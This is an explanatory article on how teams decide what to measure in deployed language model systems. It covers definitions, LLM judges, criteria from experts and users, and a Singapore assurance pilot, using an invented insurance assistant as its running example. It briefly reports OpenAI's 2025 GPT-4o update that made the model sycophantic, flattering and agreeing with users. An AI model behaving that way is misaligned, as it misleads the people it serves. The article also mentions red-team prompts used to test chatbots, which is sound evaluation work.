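# Deciding what to evaluate in a deployed language model system: factuality, relevance and scope

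## What an evaluation target is and why it has to be chosen

An evaluation target is the set of qualities that a team intends to measure in a text-generating system's output, together with a definition of each. For a system that answers customers' questions, the target might include factuality, meaning whether what an answer states is correct, and relevance, meaning whether it answers the question and includes what the customer needs. A quality becomes a criterion once someone has written it in a form that lets a reader judge an output. The target also determines what the team won't measure. Grammar, tone and the quality of the system's Spanish may all matter to somebody, but a team with limited time will usually leave some of them out.

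Evaluators have to choose an evaluation target because the system does not come with one. Two teams can read the same thousand answers with equal care and report success rates twenty points apart because they define a good answer differently.

### The system and the model inside it

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. People at work usually use one through an application that adds standing instructions, the organisation's own documents, and checks that block or flag certain outputs. The term "generation system" refers to this whole application.

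Many generation systems use retrieval, including 13 of the 17 applications in a 2025 testing pilot by Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. A search component finds the passages in the organisation's documents that best match a user's question. The model then receives the question and the passages, and writes its answer from the passages.

A system can therefore perform poorly even if its model is excellent. If the search returns last year's policy, the model may summarise it faithfully and still give the customer a wrong answer. Testing the model alone would not reveal this problem.

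Suppose a home insurance company uses a language model assistant to draft replies to policyholders' questions. A claims handler reads each draft before sending, editing or discarding it. The assistant works from the company's policy documents, which exist only in English, and replies in English, Spanish or Polish, whichever the policyholder used. If the handler misses an error, the policyholder can lose money. Someone wrongly told that their policy covers a burst pipe may pay for repairs that the insurer then refuses to reimburse, and someone wrongly told that it doesn't may never claim money that the insurer owes them.

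### From a broad idea to a number

Suppose the head of claims at the invented insurer asks whether the assistant gives good answers. "Good answers" means something slightly different to the head of claims, a compliance officer and a policyholder, so the team has to narrow it to a written definition before anyone can reply with a number. The team might decide that an answer is good if every statement about cover agrees with the policyholder's current policy and the answer mentions any exclusion that decides the case. The team then turns the definition into a labelling instruction: open the policy, find the clause behind each statement, mark the statement right or wrong, then go through the exclusions and note any that the draft should have mentioned. Readers apply the instruction to a sample of drafts, and the number is the share that passes.

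Even this short definition leaves choices open. "Agrees with" could mean that the policy supports the statement or only that the policy does not contradict it, and neither is the same as the statement being true.

Social scientists have long had this problem with ideas such as democracy and ideology, which nobody can measure directly. Robert Adcock and David Collier set out a four-level scheme for dealing with it in *Measurement Validity* (2001). In *Position* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement challenge, and they adapt the scheme to systems that generate text. They call the broad idea the background concept and its explicit definition the systematized concept. The definition has to connect the idea to things that a person can observe. Labelling instructions and scoring rules are measurement instruments, and the numbers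 they yield are measurements. Systematization is the step from the broad idea to the definition, and operationalization is the step from the definition to the instruments.

Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every way of demeaning one. They narrow it to a few groups, including women and people with disabilities, and then to linguistic patterns that a reader can spot, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The measurement for one output is the number of times these patterns occur in it. The definition or the measurement can be wrong. The list of patterns might omit slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", and a member of one of those groups could point this out from the definition alone, without technical knowledge. The software that adds up the counts might have a bug,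 which an audit of the instrument would find. Writing the definition down separately lets people who know the subject debate it before it is turned into code. Wallach and colleagues add that teams rarely follow this order strictly in practice, since they often have to revise the definition because of cost and feasibility.

They also complain that machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models, relied on crowdworkers who had only a high-level definition, so each worker had to decide alone whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how common such gaps are. It reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests for language models, and found that 78.2% came with a definition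 of what they measured. Of those definitions, 47.8% concerned concepts whose meaning is disputed. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Evaluations inside a company usually get less scrutiny than these published and reviewed benchmarks, so there is little reason to expect them to be better.

Careful work later in the evaluation cannot repair a mistake in the definition. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 drafts from the invented insurance assistant contain only correct statements about cover, but 200 of those 900 leave out an exclusion that decides the case. A team will report 90% if its definition requires only correct statements, and 70% if it also requires such exclusions to be included.

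If the team with the 90% figure paid for more labels, its estimate would become more precise but no closer to 70%. The usual margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured share and n is the number of drafts. With 1,000 drafts, the result is 90% plus or minus 1.9 points. With 10,000, the margin falls to 0.6 points, which is about three times as precise. Training the labellers better would not bring the estimate closer to 70% either, because they would be applying the same definition more consistently.

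In 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the company's offline evaluations "generally looked good", and trials with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked it, so sycophancy could not lower any score.

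### Why free text makes the choice hard

A program that sorts email into spam and not spam has one right label for each message, so counting right labels is a fair start on measuring it. Free text is harder to measure. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) point out in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* that users can type infinitely many requests and the system can return infinitely many responses. Many of those responses may be acceptable. The survey chapter *Natural Language Generation* (2025) gives the examples of translations that share a meaning but no wording, and summaries that are all correct but differ in focus. In open conversation, even the meaning can vary from one good reply to the next, which researchers call the "one-to-many" problem.

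Older automatic measures deal with this by comparing the output with a reference answer, usually written in advance by a person. ROUGE, a family of measures for summaries, scores the words and phrases that the two texts share. Rudd and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about the Apollo 11 mission. In one candidate answer, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin land on Mars, but the rest closely follows the wording of the reference. Another answer is correct but uses "moon rocks" where the reference has "lunar samples". The false answer would get the higher ROUGE score. Rudd and colleagues recommend comparing each output with several good references, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because nobody can write down every acceptable wording.

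Some questions to the invented insurance assistant have a single answer. A policyholder who asks for the excess on the policy (the part of a loss that the policyholder pays) wants one figure, so a reference answer is enough to evaluate the reply. A policyholder who asks what to do about a neighbour's tree on the shed roof could get dozens of different replies that a claims handler would be happy to send. For that question, the team needs a definition that includes all of those replies and excludes misleading ones.

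A team also can't borrow much of its target from elsewhere. Public benchmarks give quick first impressions but, as Rudd and colleagues say, often aren't specific to the team's use. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, attribute vague targets such as "general intelligence" to the open-ended design of these systems, which are intended for a wide range of uses. They draw a comparison with car safety, where the industry at first concentrated on drivers' errors, and attention turned to the "crashworthiness" of the car itself only as accidents kept rising. In Europe that idea later grew to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Each change altered which cars counted as safe, and each drew on long experience of crashes. A team with a new assistant has no such record and should expect to revise its first target.

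### What an LLM judge does with a definition

Reading drafts takes people a lot of time, so many teams give part of the work to an LLM judge, an ordinary language model prompted to rate another system's outputs against written criteria. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) says the prompt typically contains an instruction and a criterion, often with the criterion's definition, and sometimes worked examples or a reference answer. The paper also insists that a team define what it is evaluating before it chooses any tool. This is sound advice, because the team's definition is the judge's only source for what this particular insurer means by a good answer.

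Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, measured how much grading results depend on the written criteria. They built 12 artificial cloud-computing environments with known security weaknesses and assembled 72 reports on them, 24 correct and 48 with one deliberate flaw each. Judges graded the reports against different rubrics. Each rubric was a list of yes-or-no checks, and a report had to pass all of them. With six checks per environment that a researcher had written for the task, three judge models passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports. With checks that a language model had written, the same three judges passed between 0% and 4.2% of the same correct reports. Nearly all the checks that caused these failures required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

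Leaving the definition out made the judges lenient instead. When they were prompted only for an overall verdict, with no instruction to check for completeness, all three judges passed every correct report, but they also passed between 75% and 100% of the reports that had missed a weakness.

Asgari and colleagues then tried to fix the faulty rubric with more testing. A language model wrote test reports and the verdict it intended for each, and a judge graded them. Intended and actual verdicts matched on 71 or 72 of the 72 test reports in every round, but the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. The model had written its tests to the same mistaken standard as its checks, so the agreement was not evidence that the rubric was correct. One revision based on 36 reports with known pass-or-fail verdicts raised the share of correct reports that passed to above 80%. All the judges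 were Claude models, so the finding that the choice of judge matters little may not hold across model families. The choice of rubric also affected results on RAGTruth, a public collection of answers and summaries in which human annotators have marked the errors. Ten generic checks passed 41% of the responses that annotators had found faithful, while an overall verdict passed 81%.

A sound definition is of little use to a judge that cannot access the material it refers to. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an answer from RAGTruth to a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system had retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge given only this reply found no error in three separate runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it pointed to a price range in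 one of them. If the target includes agreement with the policy, the judge therefore has to receive the policy passages as well as the draft.

A reference answer does not replace them. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped the judge on questions with one right answer. On news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, giving the judge the source article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error. Adding a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of that gain.

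When a definition has a gap, the judge may fill it without saying so. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave the model GPT-6.1-sol pairs of answers in which each answer was better on a different criterion, with no rule for weighing the criteria. In 29.8% of 400 such cases, the model did not state the extra premise that its verdict needed. A team that forgot to decide whether completeness outweighs brevity would still get a column of results, and would not learn from it that the decision was open.

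A judge can also fail to follow a definition that has no gap. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) kept the replies in medical conversations fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion, so every verdict should have flipped. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of pairs for replies from one model and 32.2% for replies from another. Some of the failures may come from poorly reversed criteria, which another language model wrote and the researchers checked by hand. The judge's size may also explain the result, since it is smaller and older than the judges Asgari and colleagues used, but the tasks differ and neither study tested this explanation. A team can run the same check by reversing one of its own criteria, rerunning the judge on the same drafts, and counting how many verdicts change.

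## Getting criteria from business experts

An LLM judge relies on written criteria alone, and the engineers who build a generation system can rarely write good ones by themselves. At the invented insurer, an engineer can see that a draft reads well and resembles the policy, but may not know that a single exclusion decides most disputes about burst pipes. A claims handler knows this from experience and is a business expert, someone who knows the work the system supports and is responsible for the results of that work. For other systems, the expert could be a doctor or a compliance officer.

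Job titles are a weak guide to who qualifies as an expert. In a talk written up as AI Engineer's *Building a Domain-Native AI Organization* (2026), Christopher Lovejoy, a doctor who moved into AI companies, argues that a medical qualification alone may not equip someone to shape a medical coding product, which turns patient records into billing codes. He would ask whether the person has done medical coding and knows how it goes wrong. By that test, the insurer should start with a handler who answers policyholders every day, and then consult a director who last did so ten years ago.

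### One owner or a panel

Once a team has found suitable experts, it has to decide how many of them should judge quality. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends that most small and medium-sized firms appoint one expert as a "benevolent dictator", who makes the final decisions on quality but may take advice from colleagues. Having one decision-maker removes conflicts between labellers and prevents delays. If a team feels it needs five experts to judge one interaction, the product may be trying to do too much, according to the guide. Willison (2024), summarising earlier advice from the guide's publisher, Hamel Husain, also prefers one expert to many because this keeps the scores consistent.

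Lovejoy's argument is about accountability. He describes a company where two senior clinicians had largely advisory roles and no one clearly owned quality. Work to improve quality went slowly, and both clinicians left after roughly 12 to 18 months, taking what they had learned about the product with them. He suspects the lack of ownership contributed to their leaving, though he can't show it.

An expert can grade consistently by a standard that other experts don't share. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people with experience of grading at business schools each wrote a checklist for the same task and then graded the same model-written solution. They often gave it different partial credit. Asking only one of them would have made the scores look more consistent by hiding this disagreement.

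A panel from several departments reveals such disagreements, as well as failures that a single department would miss. Suppose the insurance assistant drafts the sentence "Your policy covers this damage." The claims handler checks the clause and passes the draft. A compliance officer may fail it because it reads as a promise to pay before anyone has assessed the claim. The call centre manager may know that policyholders who get replies like this call again to ask where to send the plumber's invoice. A handler working alone might not write criteria for either of these problems.

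Panels cost more, however, and they can lose the knowledge they were set up to collect. For *RubricBench*, a public test of written criteria (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two annotators worked independently on each set, and a senior reviewer then merged the two versions, keeping only the criteria on which there was consensus. This is a sensible way to remove personal taste from a public test, but in a company it could also remove the compliance officer's point about promises, since nobody else on the panel would have thought of it. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) illustrates the cost with HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 medical dialogues, or about 185 criteria per physician and nearly ten per dialogue.

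Some arrangements fall between relying on a single expert and convening a panel. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), one clinician wrote the criteria for each task, and a second independently checked them for gaps, badly set weights and anything clinically indefensible. The paper describes this step as turning one expert's opinion into specialty consensus, though two people may be too few for that. Still, a second reader costs far less than a panel and looks for omissions, which a lone author is badly placed to notice.

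A company can also divide the work among several experts, each responsible for one part. Tandem, which makes software that writes up doctors' consultations, began with one doctor who reviewed the notes and rewrote the instructions himself. When the product became too much for one person to cover, according to Lovejoy, the company gave other doctors responsibility for particular specialties, countries and types of note. hamel.dev makes a similar exception for large organisations that work across several fields or cultures, and advises them to measure how often their experts agree, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa that allows for agreement by chance.

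The case for a single owner rests on practitioners' experience, and neither Lovejoy nor the guide compares the two arrangements on the same system. A single owner is still the better starting point for a team like the insurer's, provided the owner has to consider other people's criteria. The insurer could make one claims handler the owner, require the compliance officer and the call-centre manager to propose criteria, and have the handler write down a reason for each proposal she rejects. Later readers could then see what the target leaves out and who objected.

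### Inside the InstructAI team

Even well-chosen experts may not produce usable criteria. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at a private American university worked with experts to build InstructAI, a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. A researcher spent 12 weeks as a member of the team between June and August 2025. She recorded 70.8 hours of observation, read the team's messages and documents, and interviewed the three developers and the experts near the end. The experts were teaching consultants and other educators connected with the university's teaching and learning centre.

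The developers first wanted examples of good advice to train the model and to compare with its answers. They hoped to record real consultations but decided against it because recording could have damaged the trust between consultants and the instructors they advised. Staged conversations with four participants produced too little text, and the transcripts needed a lot of cleaning. The team then built a chatbot that played an instructor with a problem, and paid 18 experts to answer it in writing. This produced more than 130 dialogues, still too few for training, so the developers generated 1,000 synthetic ones modelled on them. They did not have time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly.

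Next they needed criteria for an LLM judge. They drafted a set from online guides to good teaching consultation but found it generic. They also decided against standard checks such as fluency. The project manager guessed that criteria written by the developers alone would get them to six out of ten and that experts could raise this to about nine, but nobody measured either figure.

The team held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, which took nine hours of expert time in total. The developers chose people who advised instructors, studied teaching or taught classes themselves, to bring out different ideas of good advice. Each workshop began with a briefing on the project, the purpose of the criteria and how an LLM judge would apply them. The experts read the draft criteria, discussed them and edited them in a shared document. They then looked at chatbot answers beside the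 judge's scores and considered whether the criteria captured what mattered. Finally, they used the chatbot themselves.

The editing made the criteria more descriptive. When the experts disagreed with a score, they clarified wording, adjusted the numerical scales and added context for the judge. But they couldn't rerun the judge with an edited criterion to see whether the score changed, so they made only minor changes. Trying the chatbot revealed several usability problems but led to no major change in the structure of the criteria.

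Szymanski and colleagues attribute the minor edits to the lack of live testing. The format may also have contributed, because people who receive a finished-looking list tend to correct its sentences and may never ask whether it covers the right things. Every group started from the developers' draft, so the study can't separate the two causes.

The experts had complaints too. One said it took her a while to understand that she was evaluating the criteria, while the LLM evaluated the chatbot. Others kept going back to describing how they wanted the chatbot to behave. Another expert found the session intense and wanted the criteria beforehand so that she could connect them with her own work. A third wanted to change a criterion, rerun the LLM judge and see the new score immediately.

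They also worried about what would happen to their knowledge. One expert said they were giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" while the project was trying to take their job. Several said that they trusted the project because their own university ran it, and that they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial one. The invented insurer is a commercial firm, so its handlers might reasonably wonder whether the assistant will lead to job cuts. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts before they start whether their contributions will be used for training, evaluation or deployment. A handler with doubts about this can withhold their most useful knowledge without anyone noticing.

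After the workshops, the team asked experts to rate the chatbot's responses so it could compare their ratings with the judge's. For each conversation, an expert had to read the whole exchange, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. The task proved too tedious, so the developers took it over, reasoning that the workshops had taught them roughly how an expert would apply the criteria.

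That decision saved time but weakened the check. The developers had brought in experts because they lacked the expertise. They tried different prompts for the judge until its rankings came closer to manual assessments that included their own. If they had misunderstood a criterion, a judge that matched their assessments would have applied it wrongly too. Asgari and colleagues saw the same problem when a model wrote both a faulty rubric and the tests for it.

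The developers also used the scores to decide which criteria mattered. If nearly every answer scored perfectly on one criterion, they took this as a sign that it might not be important and tried another that distinguished their chatbot from a standard GPT model. This makes sense for comparing two models, but it is dangerous for deciding whether a system is fit to use. If all 1,000 of the insurance assistant's drafts pass the criterion "does not reveal another policyholder's details," the insurer should keep that criterion even though it doesn't distinguish between the drafts.

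InstructAI was one project at one university, and the observation ended before deployment. The researchers did not test whether the edited criteria produced better judgements than the draft. Although the study is good evidence of how such work goes wrong, it is weak evidence of how much the experts improved the result.

### What experts, users and models each contribute

In InstructAI, the experts always worked from somebody else's draft. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) examines the criteria that three groups wrote from scratch. The experts were five registered dietitians and five mathematics teachers. The lay users were ten people who had received help from a dietitian, or from a tutor or teaching assistant. The third group was five language models current in August 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

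Each participant worked through three scenarios in one field. The nutrition scenarios were about breakfast cereal, Crohn's disease and weight loss, and the mathematics scenarios were about giving a hint, responding to a mistake and explaining a concept. Participants first read only the request and wrote criteria for a good answer, which took about ten minutes per scenario. They then read three model-written answers and revised or added criteria for about fifteen minutes. The models did the same two steps from short, plain instructions.

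The experts wrote checkable criteria. For the cereal request, one dietitian wanted recommendations with less than 20% of the recommended daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A model-written criterion called for "a detailed assessment" of the added sugars, which leaves a judge to decide how much sugar is too much. In general, the lay users cared whether they could follow and use the answer, and the models' criteria stayed close to the wording of the request.

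The averages for nutrition show what each group missed. The first figure in each cell is the average number of criteria before participants saw any answers, and the second is the number added or revised afterwards. A dash means none.

| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | –, then – | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | –, then 0.4 | –, then – |
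| Understandable answer | –, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
| Visual layout | –, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

Each group had five members, so an average of 0.2 can be a single criterion from one person. Small differences therefore mean little, and the criteria a group left out are more informative. No lay user wrote a criterion about whether a diet was safe. The dietitians didn't mention clarity or layout until they had answers in front of them, perhaps because they are used to explaining things in person. None of the models' criteria required an answer to ask the user for more information, which was one of the dietitians' main concerns.

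People and models also used the answers differently. One dietitian read an answer that recommended unsuitable diets and added a criterion excluding them. The models mostly turned the content of the answers into requirements, so an answer's faults could end up in the criteria meant to catch them. People's criteria also change as they read outputs, which matters again when a team tries its definitions on a sample. The criteria from people and models sometimes contradicted each other. One model's criteria required the answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. When a pupil needed a hint, a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step, while a model's criteria required all the remaining steps.

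Szymanski and colleagues therefore propose dividing the work among experts, lay users and a model. Experts should write criteria before they see any outputs, and return to review outputs if the budget allows. The team can collect lay users' criteria during usability tests it would run anyway. A model can check that the criteria cover everything in the request and help people turn vague preferences into precise statements. The researchers have not tried this plan or tested whether any group's criteria lead to more reliable scores.

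Zhang and colleagues later tested the second point. They took 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one, and had annotators write criteria from the request alone. LLM judges then picked the better answer using either their own criteria or the human ones. GPT-5.1 agreed with the human choice in 54.6% of pairs with its own criteria, little better than guessing, and in 82.9% with the human criteria. Across seven models, agreement was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human criteria. Generating more sets of model criteria did not eliminate the difference. The researchers deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the advantage of human criteria is probably smaller on ordinary drafts.

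One of their examples matches the dietitians' concern about follow-up questions. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human criteria give credit for asking the user for the rate. The model's criteria score the arithmetic, so they favour an answer based on an assumed rate of 3%.

Newer work reports better results for model-written criteria, at least when experts guide them. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared generated criteria with those in three expert-written finance benchmarks. Five simpler methods matched between 47% and 95% of the experts' criteria, but only between 13% and 46% when a match also had to state the value the experts expected. The value matters because a criterion such as "gives the correct debt ratio" is of little use to a judge that doesn't have the ratio.

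In their own system, experts write general guidance once, one model researches the expected values for each question, and another checks every source. The system's criteria matched between 41% and 81% of the experts' criteria, including the expected values. Three in-house analysts then compared the two sets on 45 questions without knowing which was which, and each significantly preferred the generated set. The graders in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, who had written their own checklists first, also rated every automatically generated checklist acceptable or mainly acceptable.

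These results weaken the case for having experts write every criterion. Experts are more useful for adding information that a model can't get from the request. At the insurer, a model can draft the criterion "states the correct excess," but a handler has to add that the correct figure is in the policyholder's current schedule and that the general brochure shows a different one.

### Whether experts speak for the people affected

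One objection to getting criteria from business experts is that they work for the firm. A claims handler may be honest and skilled and still regard an unnecessary payment as a worse error than a valid claim that nobody makes. The company's accounts show the payment but not the missed claim, because the policyholder left believing there was nothing to claim. Criteria drawn only from the claims department could build that imbalance into the definition of a good answer. Chehbouni and colleagues ask anyone setting up an LLM judge to consider, among other things, what the criteria miss and whose values they embed.

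Evaluators can also ask users, and there is some evidence from medicine that users notice different things than experts do. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined a Google chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Three doctors rated 272 conversations for safety, appropriateness, comprehensiveness and fit with the patient's situation. The users reported how prepared and satisfied they felt in 460 surveys. Where a conversation had both kinds of rating, the two were not significantly correlated.

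A correlation weaker than 0.30 may still exist, because the researchers only tested for a stronger one. The two groups also agreed on which chatbot was better. The purpose-built chatbot scored higher than a version with minimal instructions on both the doctors' measure of comprehensiveness (67.2% against 50.6%) and the share of patients who felt prepared (73.8% against 57.0%). A team choosing between two systems might therefore reach the same decision whichever group it asked, but it would get different lists of which individual answers failed.

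Doctors and patients were answering different questions in that study, so some divergence was expected. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), both groups rated conversations on some of the same criteria, and clinicians' ratings tended to be more favourable than patients', although most patients were also positive. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that lay readers were most satisfied with AI answers about cardiology, while clinicians rated answers about endocrinology highest. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the readers' scores for the two specialties were 4.09 and 4.00 out of 5, a difference well within the margin of error, and the readers were not the patients who had sent the messages.

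Adding users improves the target, but it doesn't settle whose view should prevail. The lay users in the nutrition study wrote nothing about safety, and the users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update liked it. A policyholder may well prefer a draft that gives a favourable answer. The insurer should therefore use policyholders to find missing criteria, but should not use their satisfaction to judge whether a statement about cover is right. It should include people whose claims it turned down, since they have seen the errors the claims department is least likely to notice. If the owner rejects one of their proposals, she should record her reason, as she would for a colleague.

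### Questions that produce usable criteria

Experts asked to list their criteria often reply with words such as "clear" and "accurate", which a judge can interpret in almost any way. Questions about a particular case get more specific answers. In the case below, a policyholder writes about a burst pipe. The insurer and the answers are invented. The owner answers the first five questions before she sees any drafts, and a policyholder answers the last.

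| Question | First answer | Criterion after a follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| What must the reply contain? | "Whether they're covered." | States whether the policy covers the damage and names any exclusion that decides the case. |
| Which figure would you check, and where? | "The excess." | Gives the excess shown in the policyholder's current schedule. |
| What would stop you sending an otherwise good reply? | "Promising them money." | Does not say or imply that the insurer will pay before a handler has assessed the claim. |
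| When should the assistant hold back? | "When we don't know what caused it." | If cover depends on the cause and the message doesn't give it, asks for the cause and gives no verdict. |
| Who could lose out from a reply that you would pass? | "Someone who gives up too early." | If it says that the policy does not cover the damage, explains how to challenge that. |
| After reading this reply, what would you do next? | "Get it fixed and send you the bill." | Mentions any approval the policyholder needs before paying for repairs. |

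A handler could easily fail to predict the policyholder's answer, because handlers know that the insurer wants to approve large repairs first and may forget that other people don't know this.

The owner should then read some real drafts. In Husain's method, as Willison describes it, the expert answers a single yes-or-no question, whether the AI achieved the desired outcome, and writes a critique explaining each verdict. For the insurer, the question could be "Would you send this?" Suppose the handler rejects a draft and writes "too vague". The interviewer asks which sentence was vague and what it should have said. The handler points to "some water damage may be excluded" and says that the policy excludes leaks that went on for more than 14 days. The criterion becomes "gives the time limit when an exclusion depends on one."

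Someone should run the judge with the new criterion on that draft, and on a few she would send, while she is still in the room. The InstructAI experts never got to do this. If the judge fails a draft she would send, she can read its explanation, find the word it interpreted differently than she did, and change the criterion.

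## Choosing which qualities and risks to measure

Interviews with experts and users usually give a team more criteria than it can measure. Published lists of AI risks add others, from discriminatory language to leaked trade secrets. Each criterion on the final list needs a definition, test questions and people to check the labels, so the invented insurer might start with forty criteria and have the budget to measure five.

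Organisations rarely publish how they choose which qualities and risks to measure. An exception is the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched in February 2025.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The pilot paired 17 deployers (organisations that had put a generation system to use or built one for clients) with 16 firms that specialise in testing such systems. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore. The deployers' applications included tools for summarising medical reports, screening job candidates and drafting emails to bank clients. Nine applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open only to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served the deployer's own staff. The pilot required an outside firm to test the application, not just the model inside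 it.

Each deployer first named the risks that mattered most to it. The pairs then tested some of these in the time available. The AI Verify Foundation counted how many applications they tested for each risk:

| Risk | Applications tested |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy, including incomplete or unstable answers | 15 |
| Breach of regulations or internal rules that apply to the use | 9 |
| Content safety (harmful or offensive output) | 9 |
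| Damage to reputation | 5 |
| Unfair bias | 5 |
| Security | 3 |
| Inappropriate disclosure of data | 3 |
| Too little transparency for users | 1 |

That makes 50 tested risks, or about three per application. Although the deployers had specialist help, they left another 15 high-priority risks untested during the pilot, almost a quarter of all those they named.

The ranking in the table reflects the pilot's mix of applications, so other teams shouldn't copy it. Fifteen of the 17 applications summarised text and 12 extracted data from documents, and the obvious way for such a system to fail is to misstate what the source says. Other uses led to other priorities. The company behind the candidate-screening tool put unfair bias first because many countries' recruitment laws address it. Checkmate, which runs a service for checking suspected scams, worried that attackers might trick the service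 into calling a fraudulent message genuine.

The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot is evidence of how 17 organisations chose what to measure, but not of how well their systems worked. It also can't show whether the organisations chose well, since that would require knowing which failures later did harm.

Participants found it difficult to choose what to measure. Martin Saerbeck of AIQURIS, a firm that profiles AI risks, said that running tests was the easy part and that knowing which ones to run was hard. The foundation says the choice is difficult because the public lists of risks are long and keep changing, few organisations have automated these tasks before, and good free text is hard to specify. It describes two ways to reach a shorter list, starting either from a full catalogue of risks or from the deployer's own worries.

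### Selecting from a full list of risks

In the structured approach, a team takes a comprehensive risk framework, often one already matched to laws and guidelines, and rates each risk for its own use. AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) shows how the bank Standard Chartered did this with the consultancy PwC. The bank's system drafts emails about investments that relationship managers can send to their wealthy clients.

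PwC and the bank matched nine risk areas to the categories the bank already used for managing risk. They judged breaches of internal rules and damage to trust or reputation to be the two most relevant. They used these two to derive six qualities to test: accuracy, completeness, coherence, engagement, compliance with internal rules, and robustness, which here meant that repeated drafts for the same client should be similar. They gave a reason for testing each quality, such as that an email promising a return may break compliance rules.

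The bank also shared the instructions it had written for the system. PwC extracted the requirements from them and had an LLM judge work out what percentage each draft met. This is a quick way to get checkable criteria, but they omit anything the instructions leave out. If the bank had forgotten to tell the system to mention a fee, the judge wouldn't check for it.

PwC and the bank rated all six qualities as high impact, so their ratings would not help a team with time for only three choose among them. They also gave no individual reasons for leaving out the other seven areas. One of these was breach of industry regulation, whose examples included mis-selling financial products. The check for promises covers part of that risk, but a reader can't tell whether the bank considered this enough.

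AI Verify Foundation's *Ultra mAinds x AIQURIS x AIDX* (2025) provides a second example, a platform that companies use to search and translate their documents. AIQURIS rated the platform under six headings: legal, security, ethics, performance, safety and sustainability. Legal risks were the most pronounced, with critical concerns about accountability, contracts, confidential data, discrimination and misuse. The testing firm AIDX then tested translation accuracy and the system's tendency to produce harmful content.

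This mismatch is partly reasonable. Testers can't tell from a system's outputs who is accountable for them or whether the company keeps an adequate audit trail. They would have to read the contracts and inspect the logs, and the pilot covered only technical tests. Testing translation also made sense because it was one of the platform's main selling points. However, discrimination and confidentiality problems do show up in outputs, but those two topics shared about 160 test prompts per language with four others. AIDX already had automated tests for translation and harmful content, which may also have influenced the choice.

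According to the foundation, the structured approach is more reassuring when regulatory compliance is a key concern. A team working from a full list can also find risks that none of its members would have thought of.

### Starting from what matters to the deployer

The other approach starts with what the deployer and the people affected care about, rather than with the frameworks. Fourtitude, which supplies a customer service chatbot to public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, was concerned about replies that might offend Malaysian religious, cultural or racial sensitivities. AIDX wrote starting prompts about these sensitivities and used them to generate attacks on the chatbot. A general framework would have listed offensive content without specifying what people in Malaysia find offensive. The evaluation of Changi Airport's public chatbot followed the same approach.

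The foundation considers this route faster and more pragmatic, but warns that the team may later have to justify its decisions. The route also depends heavily on who takes part. For example, the lay users who wrote criteria for nutrition advice wrote none about whether a diet was safe.

A team can combine the two approaches. At the insurer, the claims handler who owns the target could start by listing the worst replies she can imagine sending. She could then spend an afternoon going through a published list, looking only for what she had missed.

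She would still have to rank what she found. NCS, a technology company that helped test a career guidance chatbot, recommends ranking failures by impact in *Assuring trustworthy AI* (2026). It considers an overly informal tone far less serious than invented details of a government programme. Rough numbers can help with the ranking, because the most common fault is often not the most harmful.

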